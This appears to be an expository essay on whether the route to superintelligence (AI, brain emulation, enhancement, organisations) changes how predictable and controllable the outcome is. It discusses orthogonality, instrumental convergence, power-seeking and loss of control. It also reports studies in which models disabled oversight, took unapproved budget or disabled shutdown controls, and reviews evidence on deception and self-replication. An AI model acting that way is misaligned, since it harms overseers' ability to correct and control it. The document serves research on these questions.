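# Does the route to superintelligence affect how predictable and controllable the outcome is?

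## What superintelligence is and how it might be reached

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. Nobody has produced one yet, but researchers have proposed several routes, meaning sequences of technologies and methods by which people could first reach superintelligence. Programmers could write or train it as software. Neuroscientists could copy a human brain into a computer. Biologists could raise people's intelligence, engineers could connect brains to machines, and better institutions could make groups of ordinary people far more capable than any group is now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared these routes in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought they may well lead to much the same capabilities, but that the choice of route could still affect how much control humans have over the use of those capabilities.

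Generality is the hardest part of Bostrom's definition to meet. Chess programs beat the best humans, but he does not count them as superintelligent because they can only play chess. The definition does not depend on what the intellect consists of or whether it is conscious, and it does not require wisdom. Bostrom describes a vast, efficient organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but that neglects precautions against threats to its own existence, grows explosively for a while and collapses. That organisation would still be a superintelligence if it were capable enough. The definition therefore does not imply that a superintelligent system will behave sensibly.

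The threshold for superintelligence is partly a matter of choice. Bostrom measures against the early twenty-first century. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and sets the threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) much higher. An ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people with unlimited time and tools could match any machine by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. The choice of threshold affects how the routes compare. Bostrom thought that biology could produce only relatively weak forms of superintelligence,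 which might meet his threshold but fall well short of DeepMind's.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a copied brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

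A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing group or system. Nick Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Such a collective does best on problems that its members can split into parts and check separately.

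Quality superintelligence is harder to picture, because nobody has met a mind of much higher quality than the best human one. Bostrom defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. His example is elephants, which probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do but lack complex language and make few if any long-term plans. Running an elephant's brain faster would not give it these abilities. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass elephants or chimpanzees.

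The researcher Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading guide to this part of the book, doubts that the collective form offers anything that speed does not. A group has to divide its tasks and communicate among its members, so a comparably fast single mind should do at least as well. Groups bring a variety of knowledge and approaches, but one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. A reader commenting below the guide argues that multiplying the number of scientists might add little, because by that reader's counts, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another reader replies that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems. Neither comment includes an analysis that would settle which explanation is right, but MegaEarth depends on the assumption that more talent brings much more discovery.

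Bostrom considers the differences among the forms of superintelligence temporary in one respect, because any form could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

### The routes

The routes to superintelligence differ in how much of a human mind the resulting system retains. De novo machine intelligence, which people build by programming or training rather than by copying a brain, does not start from a human mind. Bostrom expected the ability to learn to be central to any such system. The idea of a machine that learns goes back at least to Alan Turing, who in 1950 suggested making a simple "child machine" and educating it instead of trying to program an adult mind. A more ambitious version is the "seed AI", which would redesign its own architecture and might produce a version that could design a better one still. This process, in which AI speeds up the research that produces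 better AI, is called recursive self-improvement.

That process doesn't guarantee a human-like result. Bostrom thought most AIs would be extremely alien, with no love, hate or pride unless someone made a special effort to build them in. That expectation needs some adjusting for current systems, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Genewein and colleagues think this training seems to give large models at least some working grasp of human abstractions. But a system could understand human concepts without sharing human motives, and Bostrom was mainly worried about motives.

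Builders of AI can also rely more on understanding or more on computing power. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom's 2014 article in The Conversation, contrasts a mathematical approach, which works from first principles, with brute force, such as genetic algorithms that vary programs at random and keep the best. The extreme case would be to rerun evolution. In his book, Bostrom estimates that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second; the fastest supercomputer of 2013 reached about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. A designer aiming for intelligence could avoid much of the waste in natural selection, but Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five, so the estimate hardly constrained when AI might arrive.

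Whole brain emulation starts with a particular person's brain, which technicians would preserve, cut into thin slices and scan under microscopes. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer would run the result. A good enough copy would keep the person's memory and personality, but its material, the speed at which it could run and the ease of duplicating it would all change. Bostrom also considers two kinds of worse copy. A distorted emulation would do most of the original's intellectual work but have some non-human dispositions, while a generic one would resemble an infant, able to learn but without the adult's skills and memories. He expected imperfect emulations to come first. The method is attractive because it requires no theory of how thinking works, only accurate models of the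 parts and a map of how they connect.

Neuromorphic AI lies between emulation and AI built from scratch. It borrows some principles of the brain without reproducing any particular person. For example, an engineer who found out how the cortex stores a memory could use the same method in a program without copying the rest of the brain. The program would then work partly like a human brain, but it would not have a person's life history, and there would be no special reason to expect human motives. The boundary with AI built from scratch is blurry, because today's leading models use both artificial neural networks, which were inspired by anatomy, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and which was inspired by animal psychology. But nobody derived those models from the wiring of a brain, so it makes more sense to class them as AI built from scratch. In 2014 Bostrom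 thought it undecided whether machine intelligence would be achieved like flight, with aeroplanes that do not flap their wings, or like fire, which people first mastered by copying nature.

The other routes are forms of intelligence amplification, which means raising the ability of existing kinds of minds. Biological enhancement does this by changing the brain itself. Good nutrition already helps a little and drugs might do somewhat more, but Bostrom placed most of his hopes in genetics, especially in choosing among embryos during fertility treatment, where the benefits take a generation to arrive. The result is a person with a human body, a childhood and human motives, though those motives might be altered. Bostrom points out that a state could use the same techniques to select for docility or obedience.

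A brain–computer interface connects a largely unchanged brain to a machine. Bostrom doubted that this would bring superintelligence much closer. Healthy people have little reason to risk infection or bleeding for an implant when they can use a screen. A faster connection would not help much, because the retina already transmits nearly ten million bits per second and the time it takes to make sense of information is what limits human thought. An implant that sped up this step would have to take over most of what the brain does, so its makers would already have a human-level AI and would not need to implant it. Passing thoughts directly from one brain to another is difficult because each brain develops its own way of representing concepts. An interface would have to translate between them, and anyone who understood brains well enough to build it could probably also build neuromorphic AI.

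He did find one experiment impressive. Researchers fitted rats with an implant in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and trained it to recognise the firing patterns for "left lever" and "right lever". When the implant sent on an especially clear version of the correct pattern, the rats performed better than normal. This did enhance their memory, but the rats only had to remember which of two levers to press, and unlike people, they could not use written notes instead.

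Networks and organisations change only the connections between people, who remain ordinary humans. A group's ability to solve problems depends on its members' abilities, how easily they communicate, and distortions such as status games and concealed information. Progress could therefore come from easier communication, reliable lie detectors, or prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Bostrom also considers whether the internet might one day "wake up". He finds one version plausible, in which many people spend years improving search, software agents and the protocols between them until a last missing piece completes the system, and he treats that as a case of AI.

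### One destination, different degrees of control

Bostrom makes the convergence claim, that different routes to superintelligence end in much the same capabilities. In the summary of his second chapter he writes, "That there are multiple paths does not entail that there are multiple destinations." He reasons that cleverer people or better organisations would do science faster, including the science that leads to emulation and AI, so enhancement might well bring machine intelligence sooner and would not make it irrelevant.

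He argues that the route still matters. Even if it has little effect on the final capabilities, it might greatly affect how they are used and how much say humans have in that. For example, he suggests that enhanced people or institutions might be better at anticipating risks and at designing machine superintelligence that is safe and beneficial. This is the path-dependence claim, which holds that the route changes how well humans can foresee or steer the outcome. It is compatible with the view that the route has little effect on final capabilities, because two civilisations could end up with equally powerful machines even if only one of them understood beforehand what it was building.

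Bostrom's example compares only two cases: reaching machine superintelligence with humanity as it is, and reaching it with humanity improved. He does not present enhanced humans as a lasting alternative to machines. In his article for The Conversation, he accepts that enhancement would lead machines to overtake people sooner, but favours it anyway because more competent people would then be in charge of the transition. The comparison is tentative, since he writes "might" about the benefit and leaves the full assessment to a much later chapter.

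Bostrom already considered AI the most plausible route in 2014, according to Miles Brundage's review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, and by December 2026 it is far ahead of the others. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. They list recent AI results, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found the best models complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgment lags behind, however: when METR asked models to design new evaluations,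 its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The other routes have not produced comparable results. Neuralink has US permission for the first pivotal trial of its brain implant, after work with about thirty participants, but Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, describes the implant's purpose as helping people with paralysis control devices, not enhancing healthy people. Neuroscientists have mapped the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, but Mineault (2026) stresses in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they have not uploaded a fly. Embryo selection is slow, since a child from an embryo selected today will not start work until the late 2040s.

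## What it means for an outcome to be predictable or controllable

In discussions of superintelligence, "the outcome" can mean at least three things: what a system can do (capability), what it aims at and how it tends to use its capabilities (disposition), or who ends up able to decide what happens (the distribution of power). Bostrom's suggestion that different routes may lead to the same destination concerns only capability.

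Suppose two civilisations end up with machines that can cure any disease and design any weapon. In one, the machines are copies of a few hundred volunteers' brains, and dozens of countries run them. In the other, a single company has trained the machines from scratch, and nobody is sure what goals they have. Most people would care a great deal which civilisation they lived in, even though the machines' capabilities are the same.

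Researchers who test current AI systems also separate capability from disposition. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) discusses earlier experiments in which models disabled oversight or acquired resources after researchers had prompted them to. Those experiments show that models can do such things, but not whether a model would choose to if it had an ordinary alternative and had been told not to. Who holds power is a separate question, because a superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted would have a good disposition from the owner's point of view but might leave everyone else with no say.

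### Forecasting and steering

Predictability is how well people can say beforehand what the outcome will be. Controllability is how much people's choices can change the outcome in the direction they intend. One route can be more predictable but less controllable than another. In a hypothetical example, route A has a 5% chance of a good outcome whatever anyone does, while route B has an 80% chance if people adopt the right policy and a 30% chance if they adopt the wrong one. Route A is more predictable because a bad outcome is almost certain, but it is less controllable because no policy changes the odds.

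Route A is predictable but not controllable, because the outcome is bad 95% of the time whatever people do. On route B, the chance of a good outcome is 80% under the right policy and 30% under the wrong one. A forecaster who thinks the two policies equally likely would put the chance at 55%, and even one who knew that people had adopted the right policy would be wrong one time in five. Route B is therefore harder to predict but easier to control, since choosing the right policy raises the chance of a good outcome by 50 percentage points.

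Route B is better here because even its worse policy beats anything on route A. But a more controllable route isn't always better. Compared with a route C, where the chance of a good outcome is 60% whatever people do, B is better only if people have more than a 60% chance of adopting the right policy. Control is valuable to the extent that people are likely to use it well. One can read Bostrom's case for enhancing people first as a claim that cleverer people would be more likely to adopt the right policy.

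Steering also requires some foresight. If people on route B knew that one of two policies would give them an 80% chance but had no idea which, they could only guess, and their chance would average 55%. They need to know what each option would lead to, but not which one they will choose.

A forecast can also succeed at one level of detail and fail at another. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers built it to play better than they could, so they could not predict its every move. They still knew that it would try to win, and an ordinary player facing it could be almost certain that it would succeed.

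The article then describes a program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to do far better. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the observer missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer can forecast the result of the game only because they know what Deep Blue is trying to do, so the example applies to a superintelligence only if somebody knows what it is trying to do. Even then, predicting the outcome doesn't make it controllable, just as a player who correctly expects to lose to Deep Blue can't use that prediction to avoid losing.

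### Control over what, and by whom

Deep Blue's programmers did have one kind of control, because they had set the starting conditions. Bostrom puts much of his hope in this kind. Humans get to make the first move, and he asks whether they could "engineer initial conditions" that would let them survive an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in machine intelligence. The alternative is to control a running system by watching what it does and correcting it or switching it off. Setting the starting conditions doesn't require anyone to keep up with the system afterwards, but people have to get them right beforehand. Controlling a running system lets people fix their mistakes, but only if the system accepts correction or cannot prevent it.

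Control over a running system also comes in several forms. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them, and under intention-based control, it works out what the person giving the order wants. Under delegated control, it does whatever it believes people would approve of, without waiting for an order. Literal obedience is dangerous when an order is badly worded, while full delegation means that people no longer command anything. Between these extremes, giving a system more freedom to interpret its orders reduces accidents caused by literal obedience but makes its behavior harder for developers to predict.

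Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Predicting a system is different from steering it. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could switch it off whenever they liked. The review covers 19 studies of properties that might allow an AI system to escape control, such as deceiving people or copying itself, and concludes that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not an estimate of probability. Seven assessments bear on strategic deception, but only two studies cover self-replication, and their results conflict. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The studies tested models available up to mid-2025, so the grade is of little use for judging the much stronger agents of December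 2026.

The review leaves out what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control, which can happen even if no AI is hostile. Competition or trust leads people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until nobody understands those decisions well enough to intervene.

Control also differs from alignment, which means making an AI system's dispositions match what its makers, or people generally, intend. A system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will stay under their control. But Uuk and colleagues point out that developers might control a misaligned system with enough safety measures, much as a bank can safely employ a dishonest clerk if someone checks every transaction.

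"Its makers, or people generally" covers groups with very different interests. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's perspective, but a firm could have complete control over a superintelligence while everyone outside the firm had none. A state that selected embryos for obedience would increase its own control over the future and take control away from its citizens. If enhanced people come first, they may be in control. They would still be human, but an unenhanced person might have as little influence over them as over a superintelligent machine. Anyone who claims that one route is more controllable than another therefore needs to specify who would have control.

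### Whether intelligence determines motives

Observers can forecast Deep Blue's results because they know its aim. With a superintelligence, one might hope to do the same without learning its aims, by assuming that any sufficiently intelligent being arrives at sensible ones. If so, the route would make little difference to its dispositions, because every route would lead to the same ones.

Bostrom (2012) rejects this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple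 system might not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

He also warns against judging how much possible minds could vary by how much people do. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical. An intelligent alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

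The main objection is that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses a version by the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who argue that a superintelligence reasons better than people about everything else, so it should also reason better about ethics and be able to see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile purpose for the whole universe. Dung replies that the thesis is about goals, and that knowing what is right is different from caring about it. A machine could reason very well about ethics and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would have no motive to change it, because changing it would mean fewer paperclips. People do revise their deepest aims, and one of Dung's answers is that machines may differ from people in this respect. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental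 vs general intelligence distinction*, also concludes that the standard argument for AI risk survives Müller and Cannon's criticism.

A more technical objection starts from the strong form of moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. If there are objective moral truths and a superintelligence knows them, it would seem to follow that it is motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but that would not have prevented the deaths.

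These replies defend a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from that claim to the much stronger one that intelligence and motives will be almost unrelated in practice. Bostrom avoids this, noting that the thesis makes strange combinations of intelligence and motives logically possible but doesn't make any particular combination easy to build. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

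*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence can't be separated from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so an evolved intelligence already has values. This may well be true of animals, but engineers can choose what to train an AI system for. Dung points out that they can use reinforcement learning to train a system to score well on almost any measure of reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever because this collected points. Dung accepts that it is an open question whether almost any reward could also produce a system with broad real-world competence, and whether the reasoning extends to other ways of training. So it seems safe to say that a highly intelligent system could have strange motives, but how likely they are depends on how people build it, which is a reason to think that the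 route matters.

### Three grounds for predicting motives

If people cannot infer what a superintelligence wants from its intelligence alone, they need another basis for a forecast. Bostrom suggests three in his 2012 paper and discusses them again in chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will pursue. The first is design competence. If the builders can give a system a goal that it keeps, then anyone who knows what the builders want can predict what the system will pursue, perhaps before it exists. The second is inheritance. A faithful copy of a human brain might have the original person's motives, and might keep some of them even after further enhancement made it superintelligent. Bostrom cautions that the copying or the later changes could easily corrupt those motives. The third is convergent instrumental reasons. Some intermediate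 goals are useful for almost any final goal, so people may be able to predict that a superintelligence will pursue them without knowing its final goal. Bostrom expects this to work better for more intelligent agents, which are more likely to notice what would be useful.

If people could predict a superintelligence's behavior from its design or inheritance, they would also have some control over it, since somebody sets the goal or chooses whose brain to copy. Convergent reasons would let people predict behavior but not control it, so people who could rely only on those reasons would be in much the same position as the chess player facing Deep Blue.

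### Instrumental convergence and its critics

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi has to exist to do it, and can calculate more of them with more computers. Giving a machine a modest goal doesn't necessarily stop it from seeking resources. A machine that only had to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check its count repeatedly, if doing so didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. The thesis can help us predict a machine's aims but not its specific actions, just as people could predict that Deep Blue would try to win but not which moves it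 would make.

Critics reply that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

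In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the instrumental convergence thesis. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, picks its desires at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would be rational for it. He finds that Sia would be biased only towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, if all Sia wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the milk. Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that acquiring resources "promotes" almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers two accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the frightening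 conclusion.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that they will. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals will be at least as likely to choose it. Staying alive usually fits this description, and so does acquiring free information. But real choices mostly involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and then the theory often can't predict what the agent will choose.

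His proof of this uses a choice between two options, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. Option one lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option two lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will take option one, which guarantees a result it likes, whereas option two gives it a five in six chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will take option two, which gives that outcome a chance of a half instead of a third. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, nobody can say which option it is more likely to choose.

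The difficulty largely disappears when an agent can gain near-absolute power. Such power would let it get almost exactly what it wants, whatever that is, so most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted to seize it. In a world of many rivals, where seizing power is risky and takes substantial resources, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little. The usefulness of instrumental convergence for prediction therefore depends on the distribution of power, and so partly on how quickly and widely AI advances.

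Tests on existing models provide some evidence for each side. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, its answer rejected the idea on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that advanced systems need not pursue crude goals in crude ways. But such an answer is weak evidence of how a model would act, especially if Dung is right that a system can understand morality without being motivated to act morally.

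Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues studied behaviour instead. They gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget without approval or disabling the controls that would shut down a training run. Each model did each task under eight different conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models from Google accounted for about two-thirds of these. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

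Models sometimes break rules because it is useful, and they do it more when nothing else will work. Mostly they follow the rules, which is closer to what Thorstad would expect. But the tasks were deliberately low-stakes, and none gave a model the chance to gain near-absolute power, the case where Tarsney's argument is strongest.

### What each route offers a forecaster

People who build AI from scratch have to rely mainly on design to predict and control what it does, and how well they can design it is disputed. If they fail, they can only predict that it will pursue the subgoals that are useful for almost any final goal. A model trained on human writing learns from millions of authors and is not a copy of any one of them, so it doesn't inherit a particular person's character that could serve as a guide.

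A whole brain emulation inherits the goals of the person scanned, to the extent that the copy is faithful and stays that way. People can also choose whom to scan with some knowledge, because they can find out a good deal about a volunteer beforehand. Neuromorphic AI may be the hardest case to forecast, because it doesn't inherit a particular person's goals, and engineers who copy a mechanism from the cortex without fully understanding it are poorly placed to design the AI's goals.

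Biological enhancement and brain–computer interfaces keep the original person, so forecasters can draw on long experience of how people behave. But that experience is of people with ordinary abilities, and mostly of people with limited power. The motives of an organisation's members are a less reliable guide to what it will do, because a group can do things that none of its members wants. Its founders can partly design it by writing its rules and deciding who may change them.

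## The argument that all routes lead to the same capabilities

A forecaster who knew which route people had taken would learn something about a superintelligence's motives. If the convergence claim is right, the forecaster would learn much less about what it will eventually be able to do. The argument for the claim has four steps:

1. Any form of superintelligence could develop the technology needed to create the others.
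2. Cleverer people and better organisations would do AI research faster, so enhancing them would bring machine superintelligence closer.
3. Machines can become far more capable than brains, so the limits of machines end up setting the limits of what a civilisation can do.
4. Competition pushes people towards the strongest technology available, so somebody will build the machines and others will have to follow.

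If the argument is right, a world that starts with embryo selection and a world that starts with software both end up with advanced machine intelligence. Most of the objections are that a civilisation may not build everything it could.

### Indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes an intellect's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do by first creating something else. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. A very fast mind suits a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, while a large collective suits work its members can divide. But as *Superintelligence 5* explains, each form could eventually produce the others, so their indirect reach is the same. For example, a collective that couldn't follow the long chain of reasoning could build a fast mind that could.

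The claim of equal indirect reach is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary humanity may already have the same reach. If people can build a superintelligence, they can indirectly do everything it could do. Genewein and colleagues limited their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010 for this reason. We also can't infer from equal indirect reach how long the intermediate steps would take or what would happen to people in the meantime.

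The step also assumes that an intellect is clever enough to start the process. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion in machines works in a similar way for people, because an "ultraintelligent person" could produce even better people, who could do the same again. A reader applies the argument to people in the comments on *SRG 4*, the same 2014 reading group's guide to the end of Bostrom's second chapter. Another reader replies that an ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer. Humans have built computers and taught them to do a great deal of intellectual work, so humans probably don't face the wasp's difficulty in creating machine intelligence.

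It's less clear that every other form is within reach. Genewein and colleagues warn that even an artificial superintelligence might not be able to upload human brains. If brain emulation turned out to be physically impractical even for a superintelligence, Bostrom's statement about indirect reach would be false as stated. The convergence claim would mostly survive, because it only requires that each of the other routes can lead to machine intelligence.

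### From better people to better machines

Bostrom supports the second step by arguing that more able people would do science faster, including AI research, but how much faster is hard to say. According to Brundage, Katja Grace looked for evidence that putting more money into a technology speeds its progress and found surprisingly little. Money is an imperfect stand-in for talent, but the finding gives reason to doubt that more input reliably produces more progress. Research can also get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A generation of gifted AI researchers might need much of its extra ability just to keep progress at its old rate.

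The convergence claim doesn't depend much on how far enhanced people would speed up AI research. Even if they worked no faster than anyone else, the research would continue, and machines would arrive later. The organisational route may merge with the AI route. One reader of *SRG 4* suggests that there is no upper limit to the intelligence of a team using better and better AI tools. Another replies that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

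A more serious objection is that enhanced people might not want to build machine superintelligence. Bostrom hopes that they would be better at seeing its dangers, but this could lead them to decide against building it. The more we trust their judgement, the less we can assume that they would go ahead.

Supporters of the convergence claim usually reply that machine superintelligence can be built even if not everyone wants it. Suppose twenty groups can build one, and each has a 90% chance of holding back whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty hold back is only about 12%. Real groups would influence one another, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why supporters put so much weight on competition.

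### The ceiling for machines

Bostrom, quoted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, puts the peak speed of a neuron at about 200 cycles a second and that of a modern microprocessor at about two billion, ten million times faster. *Superintelligence 5* reports that signals can also travel about two million times faster between electronic components than between neurons. At that ratio, an electronic signal could cross a machine 300 kilometres wide in the time a neural signal takes to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide.

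Neither number measures how fast a machine thinks, because a brain has billions of neurons working at the same time and a processor gets very little done in one cycle. The figures show only that machines need not be limited by slow parts the way brains are. Machines can also be larger, since a brain has to fit inside a skull and a data centre can add more buildings.

Software has further advantages. Developers can copy a good artificial researcher thousands of times, complete with everything it has learned, whereas training a good human researcher produces only one, who will retire. Genewein and colleagues add that identical systems can share what they learn without putting it into words, and that all these advantages grow as computers improve. An emulated brain would have many of them too, because it would also run on a computer. Enhanced people would not, so the biological routes are where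 the argument depends most heavily on the claim that people will go on to build machines.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubted that the upper limit on intelligence is so high. In remarks that Brundage quotes, he suggested that rapidly growing complexity might one day stop progress in AI research, and that it might limit human intelligence too. This could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than people, are not superintelligent. Computers might then become about as clever as people, with quicker access to more knowledge.

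If that wall exists, there may be no superintelligence, but the routes would still converge because they would all stop at the same place. The same is true of undisputed limits. For example, no route leads to provably perfect chess, because it requires searching a tree of possible games that is too large even for very advanced computers. A low limit therefore threatens the convergence claim only if it is lower for machines than for something else.

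As of December 2026, AI seems unlikely to stop near human level, because it already does many kinds of work better than people. Genewein and colleagues also think this is unlikely, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. They expect practical limits to come from the cost of computing power and diminishing returns to research.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) raises a different doubt. It argues that the idea of self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people depends on implausible assumptions about growth. This objection concerns how soon the routes would lead to the same capabilities, and they could still do so even if it took centuries. But if convergence were slow, people would live with the differences between the routes for longer.

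### Competition and the choice to adopt

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, says in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that military and economic competition often forces groups to adopt technologies that they would rather have avoided. He accepts the objection, once common among historians of technology, that technology itself "merely opens the door" and doesn't force anyone to do anything. But once one group uses a technology that gives it an advantage, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

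He describes this as selection at several levels. Two people can build more or less whatever they like in a workshop, but for their invention to spread, they need money and must avoid provoking powerful opponents. A whole society can live by its own ideals for a long time, but it must still feed itself and survive its neighbours. This is why historians who study individual decisions tend to find free choice, while those who study centuries tend to find strong trends, such as repeated wars, even though war is rare on any given day.

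Japan is his main example. Under the Tokugawa regime, which lasted 200 to 250 years, the country gave up its firearms. The government brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns until people forgot how. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would be back in a year with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice to give up guns, but the choice lasted only as long as outsiders were unable or unwilling to overturn it.

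In a milder case, according to the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain kept small local power stations partly because they suited its ideas about local democracy. This lasted until the Second World War, when the costs became too high and the country moved towards a national grid.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad make a related argument about states in general. Most countries rely overwhelmingly on technology that others invented, and Milner and Solstad argue that leaders are more willing to speed up its adoption when competition among states makes them fear attack or coercion.

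Dafoe acknowledges that few cases are as clear as Japan's. People often copy a rival because they admire it, or because they expect a threat that never arrives, so it's hard to show that competition was the cause. Military competition has also declined a great deal, although governments still respond to warnings about falling behind an adversary.

The argument has two further limits. First, selection explains how a technology spreads after someone has built it, so it can't guarantee that anyone will build the first one. This matters little for AI, which many companies are already building. Second, competition spreads the capabilities that help a group compete. This gives a strong reason to expect every surviving power to have good weapons and productive factories, but a weaker reason to expect any of them to develop capabilities that bring no advantage over a rival.

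### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, had already proposed a more general version of the convergence claim. Under his technological completion conjecture, if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Funding one field instead of another would change when a capability arrives, but the neglected ones would eventually arrive too, because either somebody would find an indirect way to the same capability or general progress would make the direct way so easy that even a tiny effort would succeed.

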